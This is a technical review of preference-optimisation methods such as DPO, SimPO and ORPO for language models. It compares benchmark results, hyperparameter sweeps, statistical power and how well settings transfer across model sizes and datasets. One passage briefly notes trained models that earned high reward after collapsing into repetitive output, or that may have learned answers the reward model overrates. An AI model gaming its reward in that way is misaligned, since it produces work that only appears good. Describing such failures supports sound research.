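| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

Every method improved greatly on the SFT model, which scored 10.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. ORPO leads DPO by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, with an uncertainty of about 1.1 points if the two errors are independent. On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals extend about two points either side, so SimPO's and DPO's overlap. Three of the newer methods therefore roughly match DPO here, and the other four are worse. The abstract describes both modified methods as matching DPO, which fits ORPO but not ASFT, which is six points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

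Each method's AlpacaEval 2 figure is the highest score on that benchmark from any run in its sweep, so methods with larger grids have an advantage. This cannot explain why the pairwise methods scored higher, because the four of them had 67 configurations in total, while the four pointwise methods had 112.

A wider search over learning rates might raise some of these peaks. DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate in the range, and NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero did best at the lowest.

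In the other settings, the methods were sometimes too close to tell apart. On the 3B model trained on the same chat data, all eight best runs scored between 10.3 and 11.4 on AlpacaEval 2. On summaries, seven of the eight had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6% over 500 posts. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points from chance alone, and rates this high leave little room to show which method is best.

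On Mistral 7B, the choice among pairwise methods did matter, but their ranking depended on the benchmark. IPO had the best AlpacaEval 2 score, 24.5 against SimPO's 23.1. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 22.3 and IPO only 15.9, and their intervals do not overlap.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each answer, raising the preferred answer's score and lowering the rejected one's. Cal-DPO combines both by adding two pointwise terms to a DPO-style comparison, and Gorbatovski and colleagues count it as pointwise.

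The distinction matters when both scores shift together. If the preferred answer has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, the pairwise loss, −log σ(3 − 1), is 0.13, and it stays at 0.13 if both scores fall by 2. With the same shift, the pointwise loss, initially −log σ(3) − log σ(−1), falls from 1.36 to 0.63, even though the ranking of the two answers is unchanged.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the worse results of pointwise losses to differences between prompts. Some prompts have higher-scoring answers than others, whether or not those answers are preferred. They argue that a pointwise loss trains the model to remove this difference, leaving less capacity for ranking difficult pairs. They tested the idea with tiny neural networks on artificial data, averaging over 1,000 random seeds. When the data contained no difference between prompts, all losses ranked answers equally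 well. When it did, pairwise losses were clearly more accurate in networks with three hidden units, but the gap disappeared in networks with more than four.

They use this to explain why the gap was large for the 8B model on chat data and small or absent in the two 3B settings. In their account, chat was too hard for the 3B model under either type of loss, and summarising was easy enough under both. The account fits the results, but without a way to measure difficulty beforehand, it could be made to fit almost any pattern of gaps.

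The evidence for the gap itself is stronger. On the 8B model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on all four measures reported. If the distinction had no effect on scores, a random split of the eight methods into two groups of four would put the best four in the pairwise group once in 70 times, for a p-value of 0.014. This test would give the same result if the gap were only a tenth of a point, so the sizes in the table matter more. On the 3B model, the p-value was 0.057 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.44 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat.

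A cleaner test changes only the type of loss and keeps the score the same. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers instead of a judge model. With the score from AlphaPO, a generalisation of SimPO, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 31.6% of problems after pairwise training and 29.2% after pointwise training. With a score from f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with a related measure, it solved 28.4% and 27.5%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, both gaps were only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

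These results also limit the conclusion that the choice of score is secondary, because a bad score can do more harm than a pointwise loss. The 14B model solved 32.8% of problems with ordinary DPO. Switching to the f-DPO score while keeping the loss pairwise lowered this by 4.4 points, more than either change from pairwise to pointwise did. Part of the drop may be due to tuning, since DPO had 24 configurations and f-DPO had six.

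### Away from the peak

ORPO's best run scores highest on the 8B model, but the mean of its best three runs is the lowest of the four pairwise methods. That mean implies that its second and third best runs average 24.4, nearly four points below its best. The corresponding averages are 26.7 for SimPO, 26.5 for IPO and 25.8 for DPO. ORPO's best run may come from a narrow region of good settings or from luck.

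A mean over the best three runs includes three of SimPO's seven configurations but only three of ORPO's 24. This should favour ORPO, because its third best run is nearer the top of its sweep. However, SimPO's sweep contained fewer bad settings, because all its runs used a learning rate that earlier research had found to work.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted every run against the ratio of learning rate to β. A higher ratio lets the model move further from its starting point. Methods with a reference model did no better in their best runs, but they were generally more stable and less likely to lose quality elsewhere in the sweep.

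This appears to contradict Ahrabian and colleagues, who found that SimPO, which has no reference model, varied less than DPO. The ranges of β may explain the difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β by a factor of 100 for both methods, but the best values fell at different places within the ranges. DPO's best β on the 8B model was 0.003, and its range ran from a third of that value to 33 times it. Most of DPO's runs therefore used a β above the best value, which keeps the model near the SFT model. SimPO's best β was 1.0, and its range ran from a twentieth of that value to five times it, so more of its runs used a β below the best value, where models can move too far. Ranges centred on each method's best β would test stability better.

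For each β, Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the learning rate that scored best and plotted its AlpacaEval 2 score against the model's KL divergence from the SFT model. The plot therefore cannot show how much a bad learning rate hurts quality. On the 8B model, pairwise methods reached higher scores. ORPO and ASFT never came close to zero divergence, even at high β, because nothing in their losses refers to the SFT model. A user who sets β too high with DPO gets a model much like the SFT model, which is disappointing but safe, whereas ORPO does not guarantee this.

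The ranking of the methods also depended on how much SFT data was used. All eight reached at least 95% of their full-data score with about 10% of UltraChat. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best, and at 3% ASFT scored above both ORPO and SimPO. The full-data ranking is therefore a poor guide for a user with little SFT data.

### A wider and coarser comparison

Spangher and colleagues list 18 methods in their table of win rates, although elsewhere they give the number as 16 or 17. Some methods, such as DPO, train on preference pairs. Others use reinforcement learning. These include PPO and its simpler predecessor REINFORCE, which makes answers more likely in proportion to their reward. Best-of-N cloning samples several answers and trains the model to imitate the best.

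The experiments trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in three set-ups. Two trained it to summarise Reddit posts, one with a reward model and the other with a rule-based reward. The third trained it to answer prompts from HH-RLHF with a reward model. The rule-based reward combined ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, with a length penalty.

Each method had three hyperparameters with three values each, giving up to 27 configurations per set-up. All methods shared two of the hyperparameters, the learning rate (1e-7, 1e-6 or 1e-5) and the KL penalty weight (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3), and the third was specific to the method. Eighteen methods in three set-ups would need at most 1,458 runs, but the paper reports more than 3,500 and doesn't explain the difference. Several of the best runs also used a learning rate of 5e-7, which is not in the stated grid.

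They chose the best run for each method by filtering the sweep on a combination of ROUGE and reward. They then used a larger, 7-billion-parameter reward model to compare each chosen model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, and repeated the comparison with a 2-billion-parameter judge. The table gives the win rates over the SFT model for six of the methods.

| Method | Summaries: 2B judge | Summaries: 7B judge | Dialogue: 2B judge | Dialogue: 7B judge |
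|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% | **75%** | 63% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | **66%** | 69% | 64% | **69%** |
| DPO | 62% | 69% | **67%** | **69%** |
| IPO | **66%** | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 68% | 52% | 58% |
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |

IPO and best-of-N cloning were among the best methods only on summaries, although Spangher and colleagues list them among the consistently best. On dialogue, IPO ranked 13th of the 18 under the larger judge and barely beat the SFT model. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline did well on both tasks, but their scores are too close to rank, since each win rate has a standard error of about three points with 200 prompts.

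The judge was only 70% accurate, which adds uncertainty. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always beat the SFT model would win about 70% of the time, and every true gap between two methods would appear only 40% as large. GRPO's 75% win rate on summaries is above that limit. This could be luck, or GRPO could have learned to produce answers that this family of reward models scores too highly.

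The published results describe only selected runs, so readers can't tell whether the order would change at the 75th percentile or the median. The order does depend on how those runs are scored. Actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method with a critic like PPO's, had a reward curve similar to those of the leading methods, but its win rate on summaries was only 56%. Spangher and colleagues warn that some models earned high rewards after collapsing into repetitive answers. In one example, the model repeated a fragment of a word for an entire summary.

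The equal-sized grids also did not cover each method equally well. PPO had as many configurations as DPO, but its third hyperparameter was the sampling temperature, and the search left out its batch size and the treatment of its advantages. Changing those two had greatly improved PPO's results on programming problems in the study by Xu and colleagues. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that tuning a single method more closely might give better results than their broad survey.

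Unlike standard DPO, their version also collects new preferences during training. Two of its three best runs have a β of 0, which would make the ordinary DPO loss constant, so the model would learn nothing. Their β must therefore enter the training in another way, and the recommended values don't help someone using a standard DPO library.

### The case for comparing peaks

The best argument for comparing peaks is that the methods need very different settings. In the 8B sweep, the best β was 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO and 1.0 for SimPO, more than 3,000 times as high. No single β would be fair to all eight methods, and neither would their published defaults, which had received very different amounts of tuning. ASFT's result on summaries shows how much one bad default can distort a comparison.

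A peak also changes less than a median or a percentile when a grid includes useless settings. This especially helps when comparing many methods, because nobody can choose eight equivalent ranges for hyperparameters that act differently. A well-searched peak is also better evidence than any average over the sweep of whether one loss can produce a better model than another. The finding about pairwise losses would have been hard to establish without comparing peaks, because a comparison at defaults would have confounded the type of loss with the quality of the default.

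A method's peak score doesn't reflect the compute used to find it. One configuration took Gorbatovski and colleagues three to six hours on eight GPUs, so searching 24 configurations for a single method would take 24 to 48 GPU-days.

Copying the winning settings would avoid this tuning only if they worked elsewhere, and the best values changed a lot between experiments. DPO's best β was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B on chat data and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. SimPO's rose from 1 to 20, the highest value in its range, and ORPO's fell from 0.5 to 0.001. Reusing the old value does little harm if scores are flat between it and the new best value, and a lot if they are not, but the peak scores don't show which is the case.

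Publishing a few more top scores does not solve this problem, because the unbiased formula for expected best-of-n uses every score except the lowest n − 1. With only the best three scores from a 24-run sweep, readers can calculate the expected best score only for searches of 22 runs or more. For a three-run search, they need the top 22 scores.

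## Twenty DPO variants, each at one default setting

A full search for every method takes a lot of compute, so some comparisons skip it. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, a single-author preprint from March 2026, Li trained 20 DPO variants, each in a single configuration with five random seeds. No variant was significantly better than DPO itself. SimPO was significantly worse, although it came first on a larger model. Li concludes that researchers should put less effort into new loss functions. However, SimPO's β was a twentieth of the lowest value its inventors recommend, which may explain much of its poor result.

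### Models, training and scoring

Li used oxRL, a code framework that implements 51 training methods on shared infrastructure, to train Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These models had already been trained for chat. The task was GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers that a program can check. Li compared all 20 variants at 1.5B, which took 100 runs, and a smaller group of methods at several sizes.

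The runs all used the AdamW optimiser, a batch size of 8 prompts and three passes through the data. Holding these constant removes many of the differences in code and data that make separate papers hard to compare. For settings specific to each loss, Li used what the preprint describes as published defaults.

### Nineteen comparisons with DPO

The table shows seven of the 20 variants at 1.5B. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the variant and DPO were equally good.

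| Variant | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | **53.89** | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

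At the usual threshold of 0.05, ORPO and DPOP would both count as better than DPO. But a test at that threshold finds a difference between two equally good methods 5% of the time. Over 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false difference would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and keeps the chance of any false difference at or below 5%, even when the tests are not independent. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at the corrected threshold of 0.05/19, or 0.0026.

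The correction is appropriate for someone searching 19 variants for a winner. If Li had planned from the start to test only ORPO, its p-value of 0.013 would have been significant. ORPO's result would still not be significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false findings.

ORPO's lead may come from the fine-tuning term in its loss, since plain SFT on the same task scored 54.4% at this size.

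### What five seeds can detect

A result that isn't significant may mean that two methods are alike or that the experiment was too small to separate them. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, or a Cohen's d of 0.8 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation within each group). A standard power calculation puts the chance of detecting a d of 0.8 with five seeds per method at about 20% before the correction and about 2% after it.

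DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across seeds. If another variant varied as much, its true accuracy would have to differ from DPO's by about 8 points for an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold. For ORPO, a confidence interval with the same correction runs from about 2 points below DPO to about 10 above. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a gain larger than most that papers on new losses report.

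The averages also differ more than seed noise would explain. Even without SimPO and AlphaPO, the remaining 18 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If all 18 were equally good, the reported variation between seeds would produce only about 1.1. A one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether all 18 are equal, gives an F of 5.1 and a p-value far below 0.001. Some of these variants therefore differ from one another, although separate tests against DPO cannot identify which. This spread is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the choice of loss is worth about 1 point, though some of it may reflect how well each default suits the task.

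### A fault in the random seeds

These calculations assume that the five runs of each variant were independent, which is uncertain. Li found that PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples, has its own seed, which defaults to 0. oxRL did not pass each run's seed to it. Training also started from fixed weights, so nothing else differed between runs. Runs with different seeds therefore made identical updates, and DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with all three of the seeds first tried.

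Such a fault is easy to miss because it makes a method look perfectly stable. Li reported it and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three working seeds each. DPO's average dropped to 49.08% and SimPO's dropped from 43.44% to 38.67%, but the order of the five methods stayed the same. At 3B, two working seeds of DPO scored 16.45% and 12.43%, so the fault could have hidden large variation.

The fault's effect on the comparison of 20 variants is less clear. Li reports that 12 of them ended with identical losses on all five seeds, yet every variant's accuracy varies between seeds. Li used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so identical models should give identical answers. The losses and accuracies may come from different sets of runs, or small numerical differences during evaluation may have changed some answers. In the second case, the five scores for each of those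 12 variants would effectively come from one training run, and their p-values would not account for seed variation in training.

### SimPO with a β of 0.1

SimPO has no single default setting. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, as does a December 2024 version of Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*. Meng and colleagues suggest a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. PyTorch's *SimPOLoss* defaults to a β of 2.0 and a γ of 0.5, and the *RLHF* manual for the Swift training library gives 2.0 and 1.0.

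Hugging Face's trainer uses the same β parameter for SimPO and an older method, CPO. A value of 0.1 is normal for CPO, which adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. A user who switches the loss to SimPO, which averages them, keeps that value unless they change it. The trainer's default learning rate of 1e-6 and its three passes through the data also match Li's settings. Those settings may therefore come from the trainer, though Li does not say so.

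SimPO's loss on a pair of answers is −log σ(βd − γ), where β scales d, the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

Suppose d is 0.5, so a typical token of the preferred answer is about 1.65 times as probable as one of the rejected answer. With a β of 0.1, the signal βd is 0.05, a tenth of γ. The loss is 0.943, barely below the 0.974 it would be if the model had no preference. With a β of 2.0 and the same γ, the signal is 1.0 and the loss is 0.474.

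The last two columns below show σ(γ − βd), the weight of the pair in the gradient.

| Settings | β | γ | Signal when d = 0.5 | d needed for the signal to equal γ | Weight when d = 0 | Weight when d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li; Hugging Face | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| PyTorch | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Swift | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

With Li's settings, the signal equals γ only when a typical token in the preferred answer is about 148 times as probable as a typical token in the rejected answer. A model could reach that ratio mainly by making the rejected answers extremely improbable.

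A small β does little to weaken training overall, because AdamW, like Adam, largely cancels a constant factor in the loss. The more important effect is that a pair's weight hardly falls as the model learns to favour the right answer. With a β of 0.1, training keeps pushing the two answers apart with nearly the same force even after the model clearly favours the right one, whereas with 2.0 it almost stops working on that pair. At this low β, γ matters very little, because changing it multiplies the weights of all pairs by about the same factor, which AdamW again largely cancels.

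SimPO has no reference model to limit this movement. Meng and colleagues attribute its low KL divergence in their experiments to a small learning rate, training data from many kinds of tasks, and the tendency of language models to retain what they know. Li trained only on mathematics problems and made 48 times as many updates per preference pair, with three passes in batches of 8 instead of one pass in batches of 128. Li's model may therefore have moved too far, but confirming this would require measuring its KL divergence or training with a higher β.

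The same β of 0.1 suits DPO much better than SimPO, because DPO does not divide log-probabilities by answer length. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments, 0.1 was also the best value for DPO, while SimPO's best was 200 times higher.

None of this proves that SimPO would match DPO at 1.5B with a better β. The 11.5-point gap is large, and length normalisation may not help on this task. AlphaPO, which generalises SimPO, had the second-lowest score. This could mean that losses of this form do badly here, or that both variants had unsuitable settings. Li's table of settings covers only the eight main methods, not AlphaPO.

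### The change of order at 7B

Li's other main finding is that SimPO rises from last place at 1.5B to first at 7B. The table compares the five methods trained at both sizes, using the runs with working seeds for the 1.5B scores. Strict scoring requires the answer in a set format, while flexible scoring also accepts correct numbers in other formats.

| Method | 1.5B, strict (%) | 7B, strict (%) | 7B, flexible (%) |
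|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | **54.4** | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | **85.0** |
| SimPO | 38.7 | **85.8** | 81.0 |

SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B is 85.82% to 83.85%, or 26 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. If the errors of the two scores were independent, the choice of questions alone would give the lead a standard error of about 1.4 points. Seed noise adds an unknown amount, because each 7B score is in effect a single run. Li lists two seeds per method at 7B, but the fault made their results identical, and the reruns covered only the 1.5B and 3B models.

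Under flexible scoring, DPO leads SimPO by 4 points, so SimPO's first place depends on the scoring rule. Li acknowledges this and argues that SimPO is better at learning the expected format because it has no reference model. That advantage may matter to a user who needs answers in a fixed format, but it doesn't mean SimPO solves more problems.

Noise and scoring do not explain all the differences between methods, because one method that trailed DPO by more than 10 points at 1.5B was competitive at 7B. But the training procedure changed along with the model size. Up to 3B, the main experiments updated all the model's weights. At 7B, Li used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts how the model can change by freezing the original weights and training small matrices whose product is added to them. A method with no reference model and a loss that keeps pushing the model to change might benefit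 from this restriction more than DPO would.

Li considered this possibility, trained three methods at 3B with and without LoRA, and concluded that model size caused the reversal. That comparison cannot fully settle the question, because Li lists no experiment with full training at 7B. The 3B model is also an awkward choice for this test. Before training, it scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring, so its strict score mostly measured formatting. Full training with SFT, DPO or SimPO lowered its flexible score by 19 to 22 points, which suggests that none of the three was close to its best setting by that measure.

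The reversal could therefore come from model size, LoRA, the low β or a combination of them. Measuring how much each contributes would take eight SimPO runs per seed, one for each combination of model size (1.5B or 7B), β (0.1 or 2.0) and LoRA (with or without).

### Li's case for using defaults

Li gives two reasons for not tuning each variant. Many people use default settings, so a comparison at defaults reflects the results they would get. Tuning all 20 variants would also multiply the number of runs.

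The argument that defaults reflect real use is sound for DPO, because DPO's inventors and Swift both use a β of 0.1. It is weaker for SimPO, whose default depends on the library. Someone who follows Meng and colleagues, or uses PyTorch's version, doesn't use the setting Li tested. Comparing methods at their defaults therefore favours older ones, whose conventional values have had more time to become established.

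Cost is a good reason to test each variant at only one setting at 7B, but not at 1.5B. Li's 100 training runs of the variants took 30 GPU-hours. Trying 12 configurations of each variant once would take 240 runs, or about 72 GPU-hours. Evaluation at the rate Li reports would add about 62 more, and at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour the total would be roughly $400. Searching only SimPO's configurations would cost less than $20. At 7B, where one run takes about six hours, training for the full search would cost more than $4,000.

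Li also argues that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion, because no variant won significantly even though the top-ranked one, ORPO, had a d of 2.48. But that is a large estimated advantage, which the experiment was too small to confirm after correction. It justifies testing ORPO again with more seeds, but it isn't evidence that tuning would make little difference.

Several other methods showed signs of unsuitable settings. SPPO's loss rose to 84 and Cal-DPO's to between 10 and 45, although the two methods still ranked third and fifth. CISPO, a reinforcement-learning method outside the group of 20, scored 5.2% at 1.5B, compared with about 31% for the starting model.

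### What one configuration estimates

Comparing methods at their defaults estimates how well each one does with one configuration on one task. That may be the most relevant number for a user who will copy those settings. It does not estimate a method's best result. It also does not estimate the median or mean of a sweep, because the defaults were chosen by convention rather than drawn at random.

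More seeds make that one score more precise but provide no information about other configurations. With the same 100 runs, Li could have trained each variant once with each of five randomly drawn configurations. The average would estimate the expected result of a single random try, which is the first point on the method's tuning curve. It would be noisier than an average over five seeds if scores vary more across configurations than across seeds, and it would depend on the search range. But a method's rank would no longer depend on a single value of β copied from a library.

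## DPO settings across model sizes, datasets and metrics

Default hyperparameters were usually chosen for a different model, and often for different data. Comparisons at defaults, like Li's, cannot show how much performance a method loses when a user copies such values. Mahadik and colleagues studied this question for DPO alone and found that the best learning rate and β depend on the model's size, the preference data and the benchmark used to choose them. A configuration that is best in one setting can be the worst of those tested in another.

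### Design of the sweep

Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the Dolci datasets from the open language model described in *Olmo 3* (2025). They ran the same nine configurations on all five models, with learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.01 to 0.04. Extra configurations at each size bring the main sweep to 70 DPO runs. They then repeated the nine configurations on a second preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and on three Llama models. Training and evaluation took 11,849 hours on H100 GPUs, 29% of which went to evaluation.

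They scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks (Elo, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2), in which a judge model compares answers. The other seven are static benchmarks, which have fixed correct answers or rules and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. Two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the chat answers separately. The main results use the Qwen judge.

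### Calculating regret

The benchmarks have different scales, so Mahadik and colleagues standardise each score before averaging. If configuration i scores x on benchmark b, they subtract the mean μ of all configurations on that benchmark and divide by the standard deviation σ. The average over a group G of benchmarks is Z, and regret is the distance from the best Z as a share of the whole range:

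$$
Z_i=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\frac{x_{i,b}-\mu_b}{\sigma_b},\qquad
\text{regret}_i=\frac{\max_j Z_j-Z_i}{\max_j Z_j-\min_j Z_j}
$$

Here is an example with three invented configurations and two benchmarks:

| Configuration | Elo | Win rate (%) | Elo, standardised | Win rate, standardised | Z | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 30 | −1.22 | −1.39 | −1.31 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
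| 3 | 1,100 | 38 | 1.22 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

For configuration 2, the regret is (0.84 − 0.46) / (0.84 + 1.31), or 0.18.

Regret measures a configuration's position within one sweep, so runs with similar regret can be very different numbers of points below their best runs. In the invented sweeps of methods A and B, A's run of 52 has a regret of 0.27 and is 8 points below A's best run, while B's run of 56 has a regret of 0.25 and is only 2 points below B's best. Regret also depends on the worst run. Adding a run that scored 20 to B's sweep would lower the regret of the run at 56 from 0.25 to 0.05. Regret is therefore reasonable for comparing configurations of one method but poor for comparing methods.

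Standardising also gives equal weight to benchmarks on which all configurations score almost the same and benchmarks with large differences, so the average can magnify small and possibly random gaps.

### The cost of a bad configuration at 4B

The 4B model is the one whose best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart, compared with a gain of 176 points from DPO itself. An Elo gap of Δ corresponds to a win probability of

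$$
P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}
$$

The 176-point gain means the DPO model would beat the SFT model about 73% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the best configuration against the worst. If the 176 points refer to the best configuration, the worst one is 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it about 66% of the time.

The ratings come from a judge model, so they contain some error. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that produced them. For 20 models from a public leaderboard, ratings from its default judge differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. If two errors of that size both exaggerated a gap, the 295-point gap would shrink to 187 points and the 119-point gap to 11. The claim that the worst configurations fall below the SFT model depends on the smaller gap, so it is less certain. However, the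 errors for two versions of the same model are probably similar and would partly cancel.

The size of the gap also depends on the grid. At 4B, the grid included a learning rate of 8e-6, 20 times the rate that did best on the chat benchmarks at that size.

### Transfer between model sizes

To test whether the same configurations do well at different sizes, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the nine shared configurations for each model and calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. On the chat benchmarks, the 0.6B and 1.7B rankings correlate at 0.70, and the rankings of the three larger models correlate with each other at 0.48 to 0.82. All six correlations between one of the two smaller models and one of the three larger models are negative, from −0.72 to −0.13.

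With nine configurations, a correlation has to reach about 0.70 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so those near −0.13 could easily be due to chance. The 0.6B ranking is also doubtful because the two judges' rankings were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of −0.27, compared with 0.90 at 1.7B. Seed noise tends to pull correlations towards zero, so it probably doesn't explain the strongly negative ones.

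A shift in the best learning rate could produce this reversal. In the full sweeps, the learning rates that did best on chat were 8 and 4 millionths for the two small models and 0.4 millionths for the three larger ones. The shared grid covers only 1 to 4 millionths, a range where small models would tend to improve as the learning rate rises and large ones would tend to get worse. A user might therefore be able to transfer a configuration to a larger model by lowering the learning rate. But five sizes are too few to establish a rule, and Mahadik and colleagues warn against using their trend to predict the best value at other sizes.

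For pretraining, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) uses a parametrisation that rescales settings as the model grows. With it, using a learning rate tuned on a 58-million-parameter model worsened the performance of a 483-million-parameter model only slightly, and using one tuned at 136 million made virtually no difference. Mahadik and colleagues copied settings between model sizes without rescaling them, so their results do not rule out a similar correction for DPO.

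They also measured the regret from copying each model's best configuration to another size, this time averaging over all eleven benchmarks. The best configuration at 0.6B was also the best at 1.7B, so copying it gave zero regret. Copying the best 1.7B configuration to 4B gave a regret of 1.00, which made it practically the worst of the nine configurations there.

Both outcomes came from the same configuration, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.01. At 4B, the best shared configuration had the same β and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so doubling the learning rate moved the model from the best score to almost the worst. At 8B, the copied configuration had a regret of only 0.29. Size alone does not obviously explain why it did so much worse at 4B than at 1.7B or 8B. Each configuration was trained with only one seed, so the poor 4B result may be due to an unlucky run.

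Some of the published regrets also conflict. In one table, the 8B and 14B models have the same best shared configuration, yet the regret from using it on the 4B model is 0.03 when copied from 8B and 0.25 when copied from 14B. These regrets should be equal, so the two analyses may have standardised the scores over different sets of runs. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the general finding that transfer is uneven.

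Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found better agreement for GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, and the rankings of configurations at the two sizes correlated at 0.90. But they compared only five configurations, so 5 of the 120 possible orders would agree at least that well. They also found that learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁶ could look promising on the small model but cause overfitting on the large one.

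In their experiments, settings with little effect on the score transferred better than the learning rate, which had the largest effect. This is almost inevitable, because any value of an unimportant setting works about equally well. The settings users most need guidance on are therefore the riskiest to copy.

### Transfer between preference datasets

The table shows the best of the nine shared configurations on each dataset, with results again averaged over all benchmarks. Learning rates are in millionths. The last two columns give the regret from using one dataset's best configuration on the other.

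| Model | Best on Dolci (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Dolci to UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback to Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best DPO configuration on each dataset was the worst on the other. Each model and its SFT training were the same for both datasets, so neither can explain the difference.

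Training length may explain part of the difference between the datasets. One pass took 2,031 updates on Dolci and 469 on UltraFeedback. At 8B and 14B, the learning rate times the number of updates is about 0.0020 for the best Dolci setting and 0.0019 for the best UltraFeedback setting, so a higher learning rate may have made up for the shorter training. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* found that in pretraining, too, the best learning rate did not carry over to longer training. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the 1.7B model did best with the same learning rate on both datasets but a different β on each. Training on 60,000 pairs from Dolci, the number used from UltraFeedback, would separate the effect of length from the effect of the data.

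The recipes in *Olmo 3* also suggest that model size is not always the main consideration in choosing DPO settings. They all use length-normalised DPO with a β of 5. The learning rate is 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the 7B reasoning model, 7 × 10⁻⁸ for the 32B reasoning model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7B instruction model. It differs by a factor of 12.5 between the two 7B models, but only slightly between the two reasoning models. The 7B models had different training before DPO and used different preference data, so someone who copied a learning rate from a model with the same size and loss could be far from the right one.

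### Choosing a run by validation loss

Choosing the run with the lowest DPO loss on held-out preference pairs takes less compute than running benchmarks, but the lowest loss does not always coincide with the highest reward. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes choosing a DPO learning rate by this loss. It also reports that the model's reward was slightly higher halfway through the first pass over the data than at the end, where the loss was lowest.

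Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss worked badly for Mahadik and colleagues. Across the five Qwen3 sizes, the chosen runs had an average regret of 0.50 on static benchmarks, 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. At 0.6B, the chosen run was the worst on chat. If scores were evenly spaced between the best and the worst, a random choice would have an average regret of 0.50, so choosing by validation loss was about as good as guessing.

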